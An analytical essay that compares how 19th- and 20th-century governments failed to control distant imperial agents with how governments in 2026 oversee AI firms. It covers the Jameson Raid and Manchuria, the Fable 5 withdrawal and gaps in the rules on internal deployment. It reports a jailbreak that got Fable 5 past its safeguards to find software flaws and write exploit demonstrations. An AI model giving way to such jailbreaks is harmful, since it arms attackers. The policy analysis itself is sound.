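The new connections were uneven. In 1878 Michael Hicks Beach, the colonial secretary in London, complained about Sir Bartle Frere, the senior British official in southern Africa: "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." Frere started a war with the Zulu kingdom soon afterwards, and *Inadvertent Expansion* counts the conquest as unauthorised.

London could exchange messages with India within a day, but messages to the Cape still travelled part of the way by ship. According to Hansard, a telegram Frere wrote on 5 November 1878 reached the Colonial Office on the 23rd. Hicks Beach told the Commons that he had sent no telegram in reply, partly because he had practically answered the question in a despatch two days earlier. A telegram could also have gone only as far as Madeira, where it would have missed the mail ship. An official memorandum from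 March 1878, in papers from the Public Record Office, considered a new cable to West Africa. Its author expected that, even with this cable, London could telegraph the Cape only once a week and would wait at least 25 days for an answer.

In the late 19th century, cables reached many coasts quickly, but much of the interior remained hard to contact. A government could contact a port within hours and still not know what a column of soldiers several weeks' march inland was doing.

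The officer in the field usually wrote the only report, so even a telegraph line to his tent would not have given the capital an independent account. Anderson quotes a historian of Russian Central Asia who found that the real power of local officers lay in their "monopoly of information". To break that monopoly, the capital needed a second source, such as a political officer who reported separately, a journalist or a rival commander. The notes that embarrassed Napier over Sind reached London by ordinary mail, because another officer had sent a copy.

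Agents could also ignore orders that arrived on time. Thomas Robert Bugeaud, a French general in Algeria, advised burning instructions from superiors "so as to avoid the temptation of reading them". An order changes what an agent does only if the agent expects to suffer for disobeying it. The pressures that led governments to keep unauthorised conquests also protected those responsible for them.

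Ten of the 55 unauthorised gains were in territories that had a telegraph station, and seven of those ten also carried considerable geopolitical risk, so neither fast messages nor the danger of war always prevented them. In Manchuria in 1931, for example, the Japanese government failed to control its army even though it could communicate by telegraph. Weaker states still have this problem. *Inadvertent Expansion* cites data from Dan Altman and Melissa Lee suggesting that in about one in five attempts at conquest since 1950, soldiers may have acted without orders from their civilian superiors. That figure includes failed attempts and small land grabs, so it is not comparable with the 22% for the great powers, but it comes from a period when governments could usually reach their commanders by telephone or radio.

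## What else made chartered companies and their agents independent?

By Anderson's figures, slow mail made unauthorised conquest more common, but it leaves much of the independence unexplained. Comparing companies that all waited months for letters may reveal other causes, as may studying people who acted independently even though their superiors could telegraph them.

### Four companies with slow mail

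The Dutch East India Company sailed the same oceans as the English one but had a headquarters in Asia. Its directors in Amsterdam sent orders to a governor-general and council at Batavia, now Jakarta, who supervised the other trading posts, including one at Surat, where the English also traded. A superior in Batavia could answer Surat much sooner than one in Amsterdam, so this arrangement should have reduced the problem of delay.

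*Information Management Across a Dispersed Geography*, a master's thesis by Fassotte (2022), examined the letters between Surat, Batavia and Amsterdam from 1647 to 1650. The company worked hard to manage information, which helped it trade. But Fassotte found no clear sign that this gave superiors much control, because agents reported what suited them. Officials in Batavia misled Amsterdam about corruption and ignored orders about going to war. Fassotte cites the sociologist Julia Adams, who argues that a principal who gives an agent military or political power may create a rival. A strong government in Batavia could watch Surat more closely, but it was also harder for Amsterdam to control.

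Three years of letters are a small sample, and the economic historians Ann Carlos and Stephen Nicholas had earlier taken a more favourable view, crediting the Dutch company with controlling its managers through generous contracts and several systems of monitoring.

Carlos and Nicholas also studied the Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs in what is now northern Canada. Ice closed the bay for most of the year, so the company's traders usually exchanged letters with London once a year. In a 1990 article, they described how the company limited cheating by its traders with employment contracts, monitoring and a social structure at its posts that suited its aims. The setting probably helped, since few other ships came to the bay to buy stolen furs.

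The Royal African Company had a much shorter voyage to its trading posts than either East India company, but it had more trouble. Its agents had to post bonds promising not to help interlopers, the English traders who broke its monopoly. Interloping continued anyway, and Norton notes that the agents' own records mention it routinely. The English East India Company reduced this threat by bringing private trade into its official system. The Royal African Company never managed to do so, and Norton attributes this to its need to please the Crown.

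The company's collapse is an imperfect measure of how badly its agents behaved. Carlos and another economic historian, Kruse, blame competition from interlopers and think poor performance by employees was not central. The four companies also traded in different goods under different conditions. Still, voyage length does not predict which of them had the most trouble, and directors evidently had ways to influence distant agents without faster ships.

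### Private trade as a reward

The English East India Company let its servants trade on their own account. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, argues that this private trade and dismissal were the two things that made the servants' contracts work. Salaries and the bonds that servants signed before sailing did little.

Private trade depended on the company's resources, which a servant lost if the directors dismissed him. Suppose he made £1,000 a year from private trade, expected to stay five more years, and had a chance to steal goods worth £1,500. If the directors found out and their dismissal reached him a year later, he would lose £4,000 of future profit. The slow mail would give him an extra year of trade, but he would still lose more than he gained from the theft. Dismissal was a real possibility, as the company dismissed its entire council in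 Bengal in 1732.

This kind of threat suits a slow overseer because it can work even if the overseer can't stop anything in time. It works less well when a single act can bring in more than a career's profits, as the conquest of Sind did for Napier.

Private trade could also benefit the company as a whole. The sociologists Emily Erikson and Peter Bearman studied the voyages of the company's ships from 1601 to 1833 and found that captains who pursued their own profits between Asian ports helped to connect those ports in a single trading network, which nobody in London had planned. When a captain used the company's ship to make an extra stop and sell his own goods, he also created links that the company could use.

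Some of the servants' independence was therefore part of their pay. The directors might have restricted private trade more tightly if they had received news faster, but they would have needed another way to reward people for spending years in Asia.

### Powers of the company's own

The company's charters gave it powers that most businesses never have. From 1661 it could raise its own forces and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers, and from 1677 it could mint money. The historian Philip Stern calls it a "company-state" because it had political institutions and its own principles of government long before it conquered Bengal. In 1689, the directors told their council in Bombay that increasing revenue "must make us a nation in India". This doesn't fit easily with Parker's account of directors who resisted territory and politics until 1754. The directors could have wanted authority and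 taxes in their own settlements without wanting to conquer their neighbours, but they were not simply merchants whose servants forced them to govern.

Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, studied how the company's directors and shareholders talked about rights, using the records of all 16,740 of their meetings between 1678 and 1795. The study looked at rights more broadly because the word "sovereignty" was not yet well established. At first the company treated its authority as a privilege delegated by the Crown and Parliament. After the conquest of Bengal it increasingly claimed this authority as a right of its own. When the directors petitioned Parliament against a rival company in 1698, they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in the dispute over regulation in the early 1770s they spoke only of rights.

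These claims affected what the government could get the company to do. In 1769 the Crown asked the company to give the commander of a royal ship a vote on its governing councils in India. The directors refused, and offered him only a share in decisions on war and peace when the king's forces were involved. In 1782 Parliament called on the directors to remove Warren Hastings, the governor-general. They agreed in August, then changed their minds in October because he was doing well in a war. Both arguments took place in London, so communication delay played little part.

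But delay did give the directors a reason to fight especially hard for the power to appoint officials in India. Srivastava points out that letters to India and back took ten months, during which a major war could start and end. Since the directors could not make decisions about such a war themselves, they wanted to choose who did. In 1773 they called these appointments "their undoubted legal right".

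Hastings used legal argument against the directors in turn. They had told him not to interfere in disputes between the "Country Powers" (the Indian states). In June 1784 he justified intervening in a conflict at Delhi by saying that the imprisoned Mughal emperor's authority was too fragile to count as such a power. This argument did not depend on slow communication with the directors.

Srivastava's evidence is stronger on what the company claimed than on how much freedom those claims secured. Srivastava counted the directors' discussions of sovereign rights from 1750 to 1775 and found the most in 1773, when Parliament was legislating to restrict them. The directors may have changed their language partly because their property was under threat. Parliament passed the law anyway, although the company kept considerable control over appointments.

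### The Jameson Raid

In December 1895, when southern Africa already had telegraph lines, officers of another chartered company, the British South Africa Company, invaded the Transvaal. The company, under Cecil Rhodes, governed what is now Zimbabwe. The Transvaal, to the south, was an independent republic run by the Boers, descendants of mostly Dutch settlers, and had rich gold mines around Johannesburg. Rhodes and his allies planned a rising by the city's foreign residents, and Leander Starr Jameson, the company's administrator, gathered a force on the border to ride to their aid.

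Rhodes had got Jameson used to acting before asking permission. *Engine without a governor* (Galbraith, 1970) quotes a telegraph conversation in which Rhodes said he had only to say "yes" to Jameson's decisions, "if you take the trouble to ask me". In 1893 Jameson had started a war against the Matabele kingdom without specific instructions, and Rhodes praised him when it succeeded.

*The Invasion*, a chapter by FitzPatrick, reproduces many of the conspirators' telegrams from a report by a committee of the Cape parliament. In the telegrams, the conspirators disguised the rising by calling it a company "flotation".

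| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 December 1895 | The conspirators in Johannesburg ask for a delay, and the company's office in Cape Town tells Jameson not to move until he hears again |
| 27 December | Jameson says he may be unable to recall men already on their way to cut telegraph wires, in which case he will go ahead |
| 28 December | Cape Town sends him four telegrams urging him to wait or warning of failure, and he says he will leave the next evening unless he hears "definitely to the contrary" |
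| 29 December | Captain Heany arrives by special train with an urgent message to stop, then joins the raid, which starts shortly after 5 p.m. |
| 30 December | At about 1 p.m. an order to return reaches Mafeking, near the border, from the High Commissioner, Britain's senior representative in South Africa |
| 31 December | A rider delivers the order at about 11 a.m., and the column moves on |
| 1 January 1896 | Jameson answers a second message by saying that he must press on because he has run out of food |

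Boer forces captured Jameson and his men near Johannesburg soon afterwards.

Jameson knew before he left that his allies wanted him to wait. The messages from Cape Town could have been firmer, and one told him that "you and we must judge" once Heany had arrived, but none of them gave him permission to go.

The official order to return arrived late. The rider needed most of a day to catch up with the column, partly because Boers held him for four hours. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary in London, wrote in a despatch printed in The London Gazette that a cut wire south of Mafeking had also delayed the High Commissioner's telegram. Jameson had sent men to cut wires, so he was probably responsible for some of the delay. When the order reached him, about halfway to Johannesburg, he did not turn back. Chamberlain had authorised spending on food and fodder to take away Jameson's excuse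 for continuing.

### A government content not to know

The British government had ways to supervise the company before the raid. At the government's request, the company had put three aristocrats on its board to represent the public interest. Galbraith finds that only one of them, Albert Grey, took much interest in anything except the share price. According to Hansard, a member of Parliament complained in 1897 that the grander directors had given Rhodes all their authority by power of attorney. Nobody used the controls that the charter also provided. Lord Olivier, who had watched these events as a young official, later wrote that the Colonial Office could do nothing short of revoking the charter and was too polite to ask questions that the company might resent. Galbraith accepts that the London directors might have been too far away to control Rhodes, but blames them for not trying.

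How much Chamberlain knew is still disputed. He wrote in his despatch that when someone suggested to him on 29 December that the company's police might be used to force matters in Johannesburg, he found this almost incredible but telegraphed a warning at once. Galbraith's *The British South Africa Company and the Jameson Raid* (1970) reports that most scholars think he knew a rising was coming but not the details, mainly because "he did not choose to know". Most also think that the High Commissioner, Sir Hercules Robinson, knew far more than he admitted. Robinson's colleague Sir Graham Bower wrote in 1901 that Rhodes said he had told Robinson "everything". This is second-hand evidence from a man with a grievance against the Colonial Office, so it doesn't settle the matter.

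The Spectator offered a more innocent explanation in May 1897. The company's secretary, Rutherfoord Harris, had hinted to a Colonial Office official, Fairfield, that a force on the border might be useful. According to The Spectator, Fairfield thought Harris meant a separate quarrel with the Transvaal, and Harris took his apparent agreement as support for the plot. In that case, both men could have been sincere, and their misunderstanding would have had nothing to do with the speed of communication.

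The parliamentary committee never received some of the evidence that might have settled the dispute. Rhodes's solicitor, Hawksley, refused to hand over a set of telegrams, although he had shown them to Chamberlain in June 1896. Hansard records a complaint that Chamberlain told the committee he was "quite indifferent" to whether they appeared. In 1902 an MP asked Chamberlain about a letter of May 1896 that privately assured the company the raid would not affect its charter. According to Hansard, he answered that he did not think he had seen it at the time, but had no doubt that an official wrote it on his instructions.

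If Chamberlain did avoid the details, he had good political reasons. A rising might have brought the Transvaal under British influence, and if it failed, he could truthfully say he had not approved the invasion. Asking more questions would have forced him either to stop the plan or to share responsibility for it.

### Carl Peters in East Africa

The German government disowned Carl Peters's expedition to East Africa in advance but later accepted his territorial claims. Peters, a 28-year-old historian, led a private society that wanted colonies for Germany. In September 1884 he told the foreign office that he was going to East Africa and left without waiting for an answer. According to *Inadvertent Expansion*, a cable approved by the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, was waiting for him when he reached Zanzibar on 4 November. It said that he was travelling at his own risk and could not count on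 protection for any territory he claimed.

Peters crossed to the mainland six days later. In just over a month, he and his companions signed at least ten treaties with local chiefs and claimed about 140,000 square kilometres. Bismarck accepted the claims in February 1885, nine days after an official sent him a full report. The claims were popular with his political allies, and Britain was in no position to object. *Bismarck and the German Interest in East Africa, 1884–1885* (2009) notes that he supervised the drafting of the imperial charter and approved further expeditions. Peters then led the new company that governed the territory. In this case, the charter rewarded an unauthorised act after it had happened.

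Peters had learned from the cable what the government would not do for him, but it had not forbidden him to go on. In July 1885 Bismarck almost invited him to repeat the experiment, telling him that the company should take what it felt able to take and that the government would see later what it could support.

Four years later Bismarck tried much harder to stop Peters, who wanted to march to Uganda, supposedly to rescue a stranded colonial governor, Emin Pasha. By then Germany needed Britain's friendship, and Britain regarded the upper Nile as vital to its position in Egypt. Bismarck asked Britain to apply a joint naval blockade to armed vessels, and Peters's weapons were confiscated as a result. The sultan of Zanzibar stopped him from hiring 600 porters. Peters telegraphed Berlin for help, but the foreign office refused all support. He left anyway, with about 100 people instead of the planned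 700.

Distance helped Peters once he had left the coast. Coastal Kenya had no telegraph until 1890, and he wrote that in the interior his expedition would be "masters of the situation". He returned with eight to ten more treaties, but they gained the empire nothing because Germany gave up all its claims in Kenya and Uganda in an agreement with Britain in July 1890. His government could not call him back on either journey. The outcomes differed because in 1885 the government wanted what he had taken, while in 1890 it was more worried about Britain.

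### Manchuria in 1931

The Japanese officers who invaded Manchuria, in north-eastern China, did not work for a company, but their case is a hard test of how much fast messages help a government control distant agents. Their force, the Kwantung Army, had about 10,400 men and guarded a railway and a leased territory there. Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji and his colleague Itagaki Seishiro wanted Japan to take the whole region, but the cabinet in Tokyo wanted to keep the peace.

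Tokyo had several warnings. On 4 September the foreign ministry received a telegram about a plot by young officers. On 15 September the consul general at Mukden, the main city, telegraphed that the army was gathering troops and ammunition. The war ministry sent a general to stop any plot, but an accomplice at army headquarters cabled the plotters and advised them to strike first. They brought the attack forward from 27 September to 18 September. When the general arrived, Itagaki had him taken to a restaurant, where he drank until he passed out. A few hours later the officers blew up a section of the railway and blamed the Chinese.

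The cabinet met at eight the next morning, and its orders to limit the fighting went out at 6 p.m., less than 20 hours after the explosion. By then the army had occupied Mukden and Changchun, and it took the rest of Manchuria over the following months. Tokyo had received its warnings by telegraph, but the plotters had also learned by telegraph that they needed to hurry.

*Inadvertent Expansion* attributes the loss of control to the army's position in the Japanese state. Under the constitution the army answered to the emperor rather than the cabinet, and by tradition its field staff had wide freedom over operations. The army minister could bring down a government by resigning. The army also supplied most of the information from Manchuria, since the few consular officials there often relied on the army themselves. The public supported the invasion, and ministers feared coups and assassination.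 The day after the invasion, the prime minister, Wakatsuki Reijiro, said he was "quite powerless to restrain the military". Ishiwara received a medal and early promotion.

### How much the delay explains

Jameson, Peters and Ishiwara are well known because they disobeyed, so their cases cannot show how often people disobeyed when superiors could reach them by telegraph. Anderson's figures suggest that this was much less common than disobedience when orders came by mail. Delay still best explains why London could not stop Napier before the battle in Sind and why the company's directors had to let people in India decide on war and peace.

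Distance explains much less about the directors' own freedom. Their charter, money and friends in Parliament gave them room to resist ministers. Distance also doesn't explain why they let their servants trade privately, which they found useful as a reward. Even governments that could send a telegram often lacked an independent source of information or the power to punish, and sometimes they preferred to wait and see whether the venture succeeded.

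## How closely do governments watch AI firms, and how fast can they act?

Slow mail gave company servants in Asia months in which nobody in London could stop them, and AI firms have no comparable delay. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google's is about 50 km to the south, so all three are about five hours by air from Washington, whereas the East India Company's directors were close to the government in London. But a phone call, a department's letter or a court order reaches the AI firms at once, and American courts have power over their offices, their money and most of their senior staff.

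In June 2026, unnamed officials complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had not made himself available when the White House called. Anthropic said he was on the phone within 75 minutes, Fortune (2026) reported. By comparison, the governor-general in Calcutta acknowledged the Speaker's 1844 letter after 75 days.

### Testing by agreement and by law

The US government sees new AI models most regularly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let government staff test models before and after release. By then CAISI had completed more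 than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply copies with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure everything a model can do.

CAISI's staff can therefore put their own questions to a model, whereas the East India Company's directors had to rely mostly on letters. But developers take part by choice. That has not changed since the centre was renamed, following President Trump's decision to rename AI "Super Intelligence" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). NIST's current description of the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still refers to voluntary agreements.

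The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models before release. The institute and the US government helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in the safeguards of Fable 5 in the weeks before the model's launch in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that added another route, aimed at models with strong hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide, with the help of classified tests, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", but they could offer less time or none. An earlier draft allowed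 90 days, until Trump objected that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). This part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Without the developer's consent, it can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers against a firm in San Francisco because the firm sells in Europe, but they are harder to apply to a model that a developer uses only internally.

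China requires firms to deal with the regulator before they offer many AI services to the public. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a provider whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, firms have needed approval before launch. Many of the rules concern the content a service may generate, and organisations that develop or use models without offering them to the public in mainland China are exempt.

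### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

The clearest evidence of how fast a government can act comes from the United States. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that could find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it first to 12 American technology and financial firms, so they could fix their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

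In June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round such safeguards.

The main events, with times in Washington, were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
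| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have found a jailbreak for Fable 5 |
| 12 June, 1 pm | By an Anthropic source's account, the government gives the firm 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a Commerce Department directive restricting both models |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
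| 14 June | Senior Anthropic technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| 26 June | The department allows selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the directive, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for disobedience.

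Going by these dates, the oversight gap lasted roughly three to four days. Jassy's warning came two days after the launch, the government took about a day to decide, and Anthropic carried out the directive in less than five hours. In 1843, the news from Sind took up to 78 days just to reach London.

Anthropic publicly disagreed with the directive but obeyed it the same evening, whereas Jameson ignored the order to turn back from the Transvaal. Anthropic could expect prosecution if it refused. It had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and an open fight with the government could have driven away investors. Unlike the conquest of Sind, the launch was easy to reverse, because Anthropic controlled access to the models and could withdraw them within hours.

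Restoring the models took much longer than withdrawing them. Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. The next day Amodei and Trump sat at the same table at the G7 summit in France, but the controls stayed in place for almost two more weeks. Officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. The two sides could talk whenever they liked, so the delay came from deciding what would count as a fix.

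### What each side says about 12 June

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) attributes the claim of 90 minutes' notice to an Anthropic source, who said the caller cited a "national security threat" without giving details. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Both accounts could be true, since the deadline might have followed the failed talks. The deadline expired at 2:30 pm with the models still running, and the directive came almost three hours later.

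David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, described the directive as a reluctant step. He said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) also cites officials who called the controls a last resort. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

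Anthropic and government officials also disagree about whether the government had accepted the launch. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to release Fable 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials complained that the company had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. But that order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme, so there was no finished scheme to follow on 9 June.

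The published evidence about the jailbreak favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic itself. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was disproportionate.

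The government has not published its own evidence, and the jailbreak may not have been its only concern. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations.

The government got a fix, whether or not the jailbreak was serious. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although the filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

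Officials had been considering action before Jassy called. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Axios reports that the administration first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before it imposed them, over access by a foreign organisation. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. The government seems to have decided within a day partly because it had been preparing for weeks.

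### A new use for export controls

The Commerce Department moved quickly by using an existing law in a way it never had before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the directive relied on powers over emerging technologies and over goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software on someone else's servers as outside export controls, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access.

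A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Fortune that the directive stood on "very shaky legal ground". According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge had already concluded that the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk was an unconstitutional abuse of power.

If the courts rejected this use of export controls, a future government might need longer to stop a model. But a legal challenge takes time. Anthropic obeyed within hours and its models were back on the market in under three weeks, so even a weak legal claim was enough to have them withdrawn.

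### GPT-5.6 and control by request

Two weeks after the directive, the government limited the release of another model without issuing an order. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT‑5.6 models to a small group of partners, whose names it gave to the government. Bloomberg put their number at 20, according to The Stack. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that officials had asked it to start with a limited preview.

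OpenAI complied but wrote that the practice should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

This was faster and less disruptive than the Fable case, because officials acted before the public had the model, so none of OpenAI's customers lost a tool they were already using. But it is hard to call OpenAI's agreement voluntary when the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw its best models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the two episodes amount to licensing, even though the executive order disclaims licensing. An unnamed official had told Axios in June that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration.

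In June 2026, then, the US government could stop or delay a release by the country's leading AI firms within days or hours.

### Why the warning came from Amazon

The government was much better able to stop the models than to monitor them. Its testers had spent weeks helping to examine Fable 5's safeguards, in an effort that Anthropic says took thousands of hours in total. Yet the concern that led to the directive came from researchers at Amazon, a company that has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models.

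Even that information reached senior officials partly by luck. Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Two sources told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy then mentioned it during a call with White House officials arranged to discuss something else, and that the officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted the administration that evening or the next morning.

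It is unclear whether Amazon was acting entirely on its own initiative. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If so, officials sensibly sought a second opinion, but they still depended on a private firm with its own commercial interests to provide it.

The government's testers may have missed the technique. Or they may have found similar ones and thought them minor, since Anthropic had said at launch that some narrow jailbreaks would probably work. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extremely strong, which points towards the second explanation. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so the department may have shut down a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly. In that case, the government already had the knowledge it needed, but the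 officials making the decision either didn't receive it or gave it little weight.

Staffing may make this worse. The executive order gives a large role to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks. The Brennan Center reports that the Trump administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The Treasury also has a leading role, but its expertise is mainly in threats to banks. An agency that can't judge a technical report has to rely on whoever submitted it or on the firm that disputes it.

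### An unpublished framework

Critics of the directive objected more to how the government used its power to stop a model than to the power itself. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was made without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. Anthropic likewise said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

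Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a cybersecurity researcher who thought Anthropic had brought the action on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was. Others suspected a political motive because of the earlier dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied that politics was involved. Without published criteria, it is hard to tell whether the action was taken for security reasons or in retaliation.

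The framework that the executive order called for could have supplied those criteria. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. After the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the government released 132 pages of records. The critic Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that these revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

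The government has some reason for secrecy, since a published test of hacking ability might help attackers. But it could publish the procedure and keep the tests secret. Currently, Congress and the public can't check whether officials treat competing firms alike or how much the government learns about a model before it decides.

The way the government acted may also affect how much firms tell it. A day after Amazon reported a flaw to officials, a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people was no longer available. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, warned that the directive could discourage AI firms from being open with the government. That would matter a great deal in the United States, where officials learn most of what they know about unreleased models from firms that have agreed to show them the models.

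So far Anthropic has responded by offering more cooperation. When the controls ended, it promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result an uneasy truce. The promise of early access covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, so someone must still judge whether a model qualifies before the government's testers have seen it.

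## What do AI firms know that governments do not?

The US government was able to have Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026 because the model was already on sale and Amazon's researchers had tried it. Officials can't stop a model they don't know about, and until a developer releases a model, it can keep both the model and any discoveries the model has produced secret from the government.

### Models at work inside the firm

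Developers usually use a new model themselves before they sell it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment and distinguish it from development, when a tool is not yet in operation. In 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

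The internal version of a model can be more dangerous than the one customers get. Firms often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may be able to edit code on the company's servers, which a public chatbot cannot do, as well as start training runs and direct other AI systems. Employees with the right permissions can also change its standing instructions.

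Outsiders have few ways to learn about any of this. When a firm releases a model, users report problems, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors examine it, whether or not the firm wants them to. A model that only employees use gets almost none of this scrutiny. Kwon and Casper add that the public has a stake in internal models even if every product on sale is safe, because firms use them to build the next generation of products.

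A firm may also have commercial reasons to keep its best model internal. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an April 2025 primer from the evaluation company Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue that a model able to do AI research would help the leading firm pull further ahead. They predicted that firms would therefore release less, and would use some advanced systems only internally throughout their service life. Anthropic did withhold its Mythos Preview model from general release a year later, but it gave the danger of hacking as the reason.

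### What the rules leave out

Kwon and Casper examined how four sets of rules, as they stood in January 2026, treat internal models. One is the European Union's AI Act, together with a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they will comply. Two are state laws from 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The last is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. Kwon and Casper found three gaps that appear in some form in all four.

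The scope of the rules is often unclear. Both state laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a developer must publish a report only when it releases a model. Both also require large developers to explain how they assess the risk of catastrophe from their internal models, and to review those assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines how much use is extensive. The Senate bill would require developers to hand over information about internal models, but its main sanction, a ban on deployment, applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

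The European rules probably reach most internal models indirectly. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law) treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. The research exemption is narrow and should not cover a firm that uses AI to speed up its commercial work. But these boundaries remain untested.

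Most of the rules are also written for a finished product that someone can assess at a fixed point, but internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that its developer assesses in January and then alters every day in February, with extra training, new tools and new tasks. By March it may be far more capable, even though no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure, and the developer decides which changes are large enough. The EU code does better because it ties reassessment to changes in computing power or tools rather than to the calendar, but it too relies on the developer's judgement.

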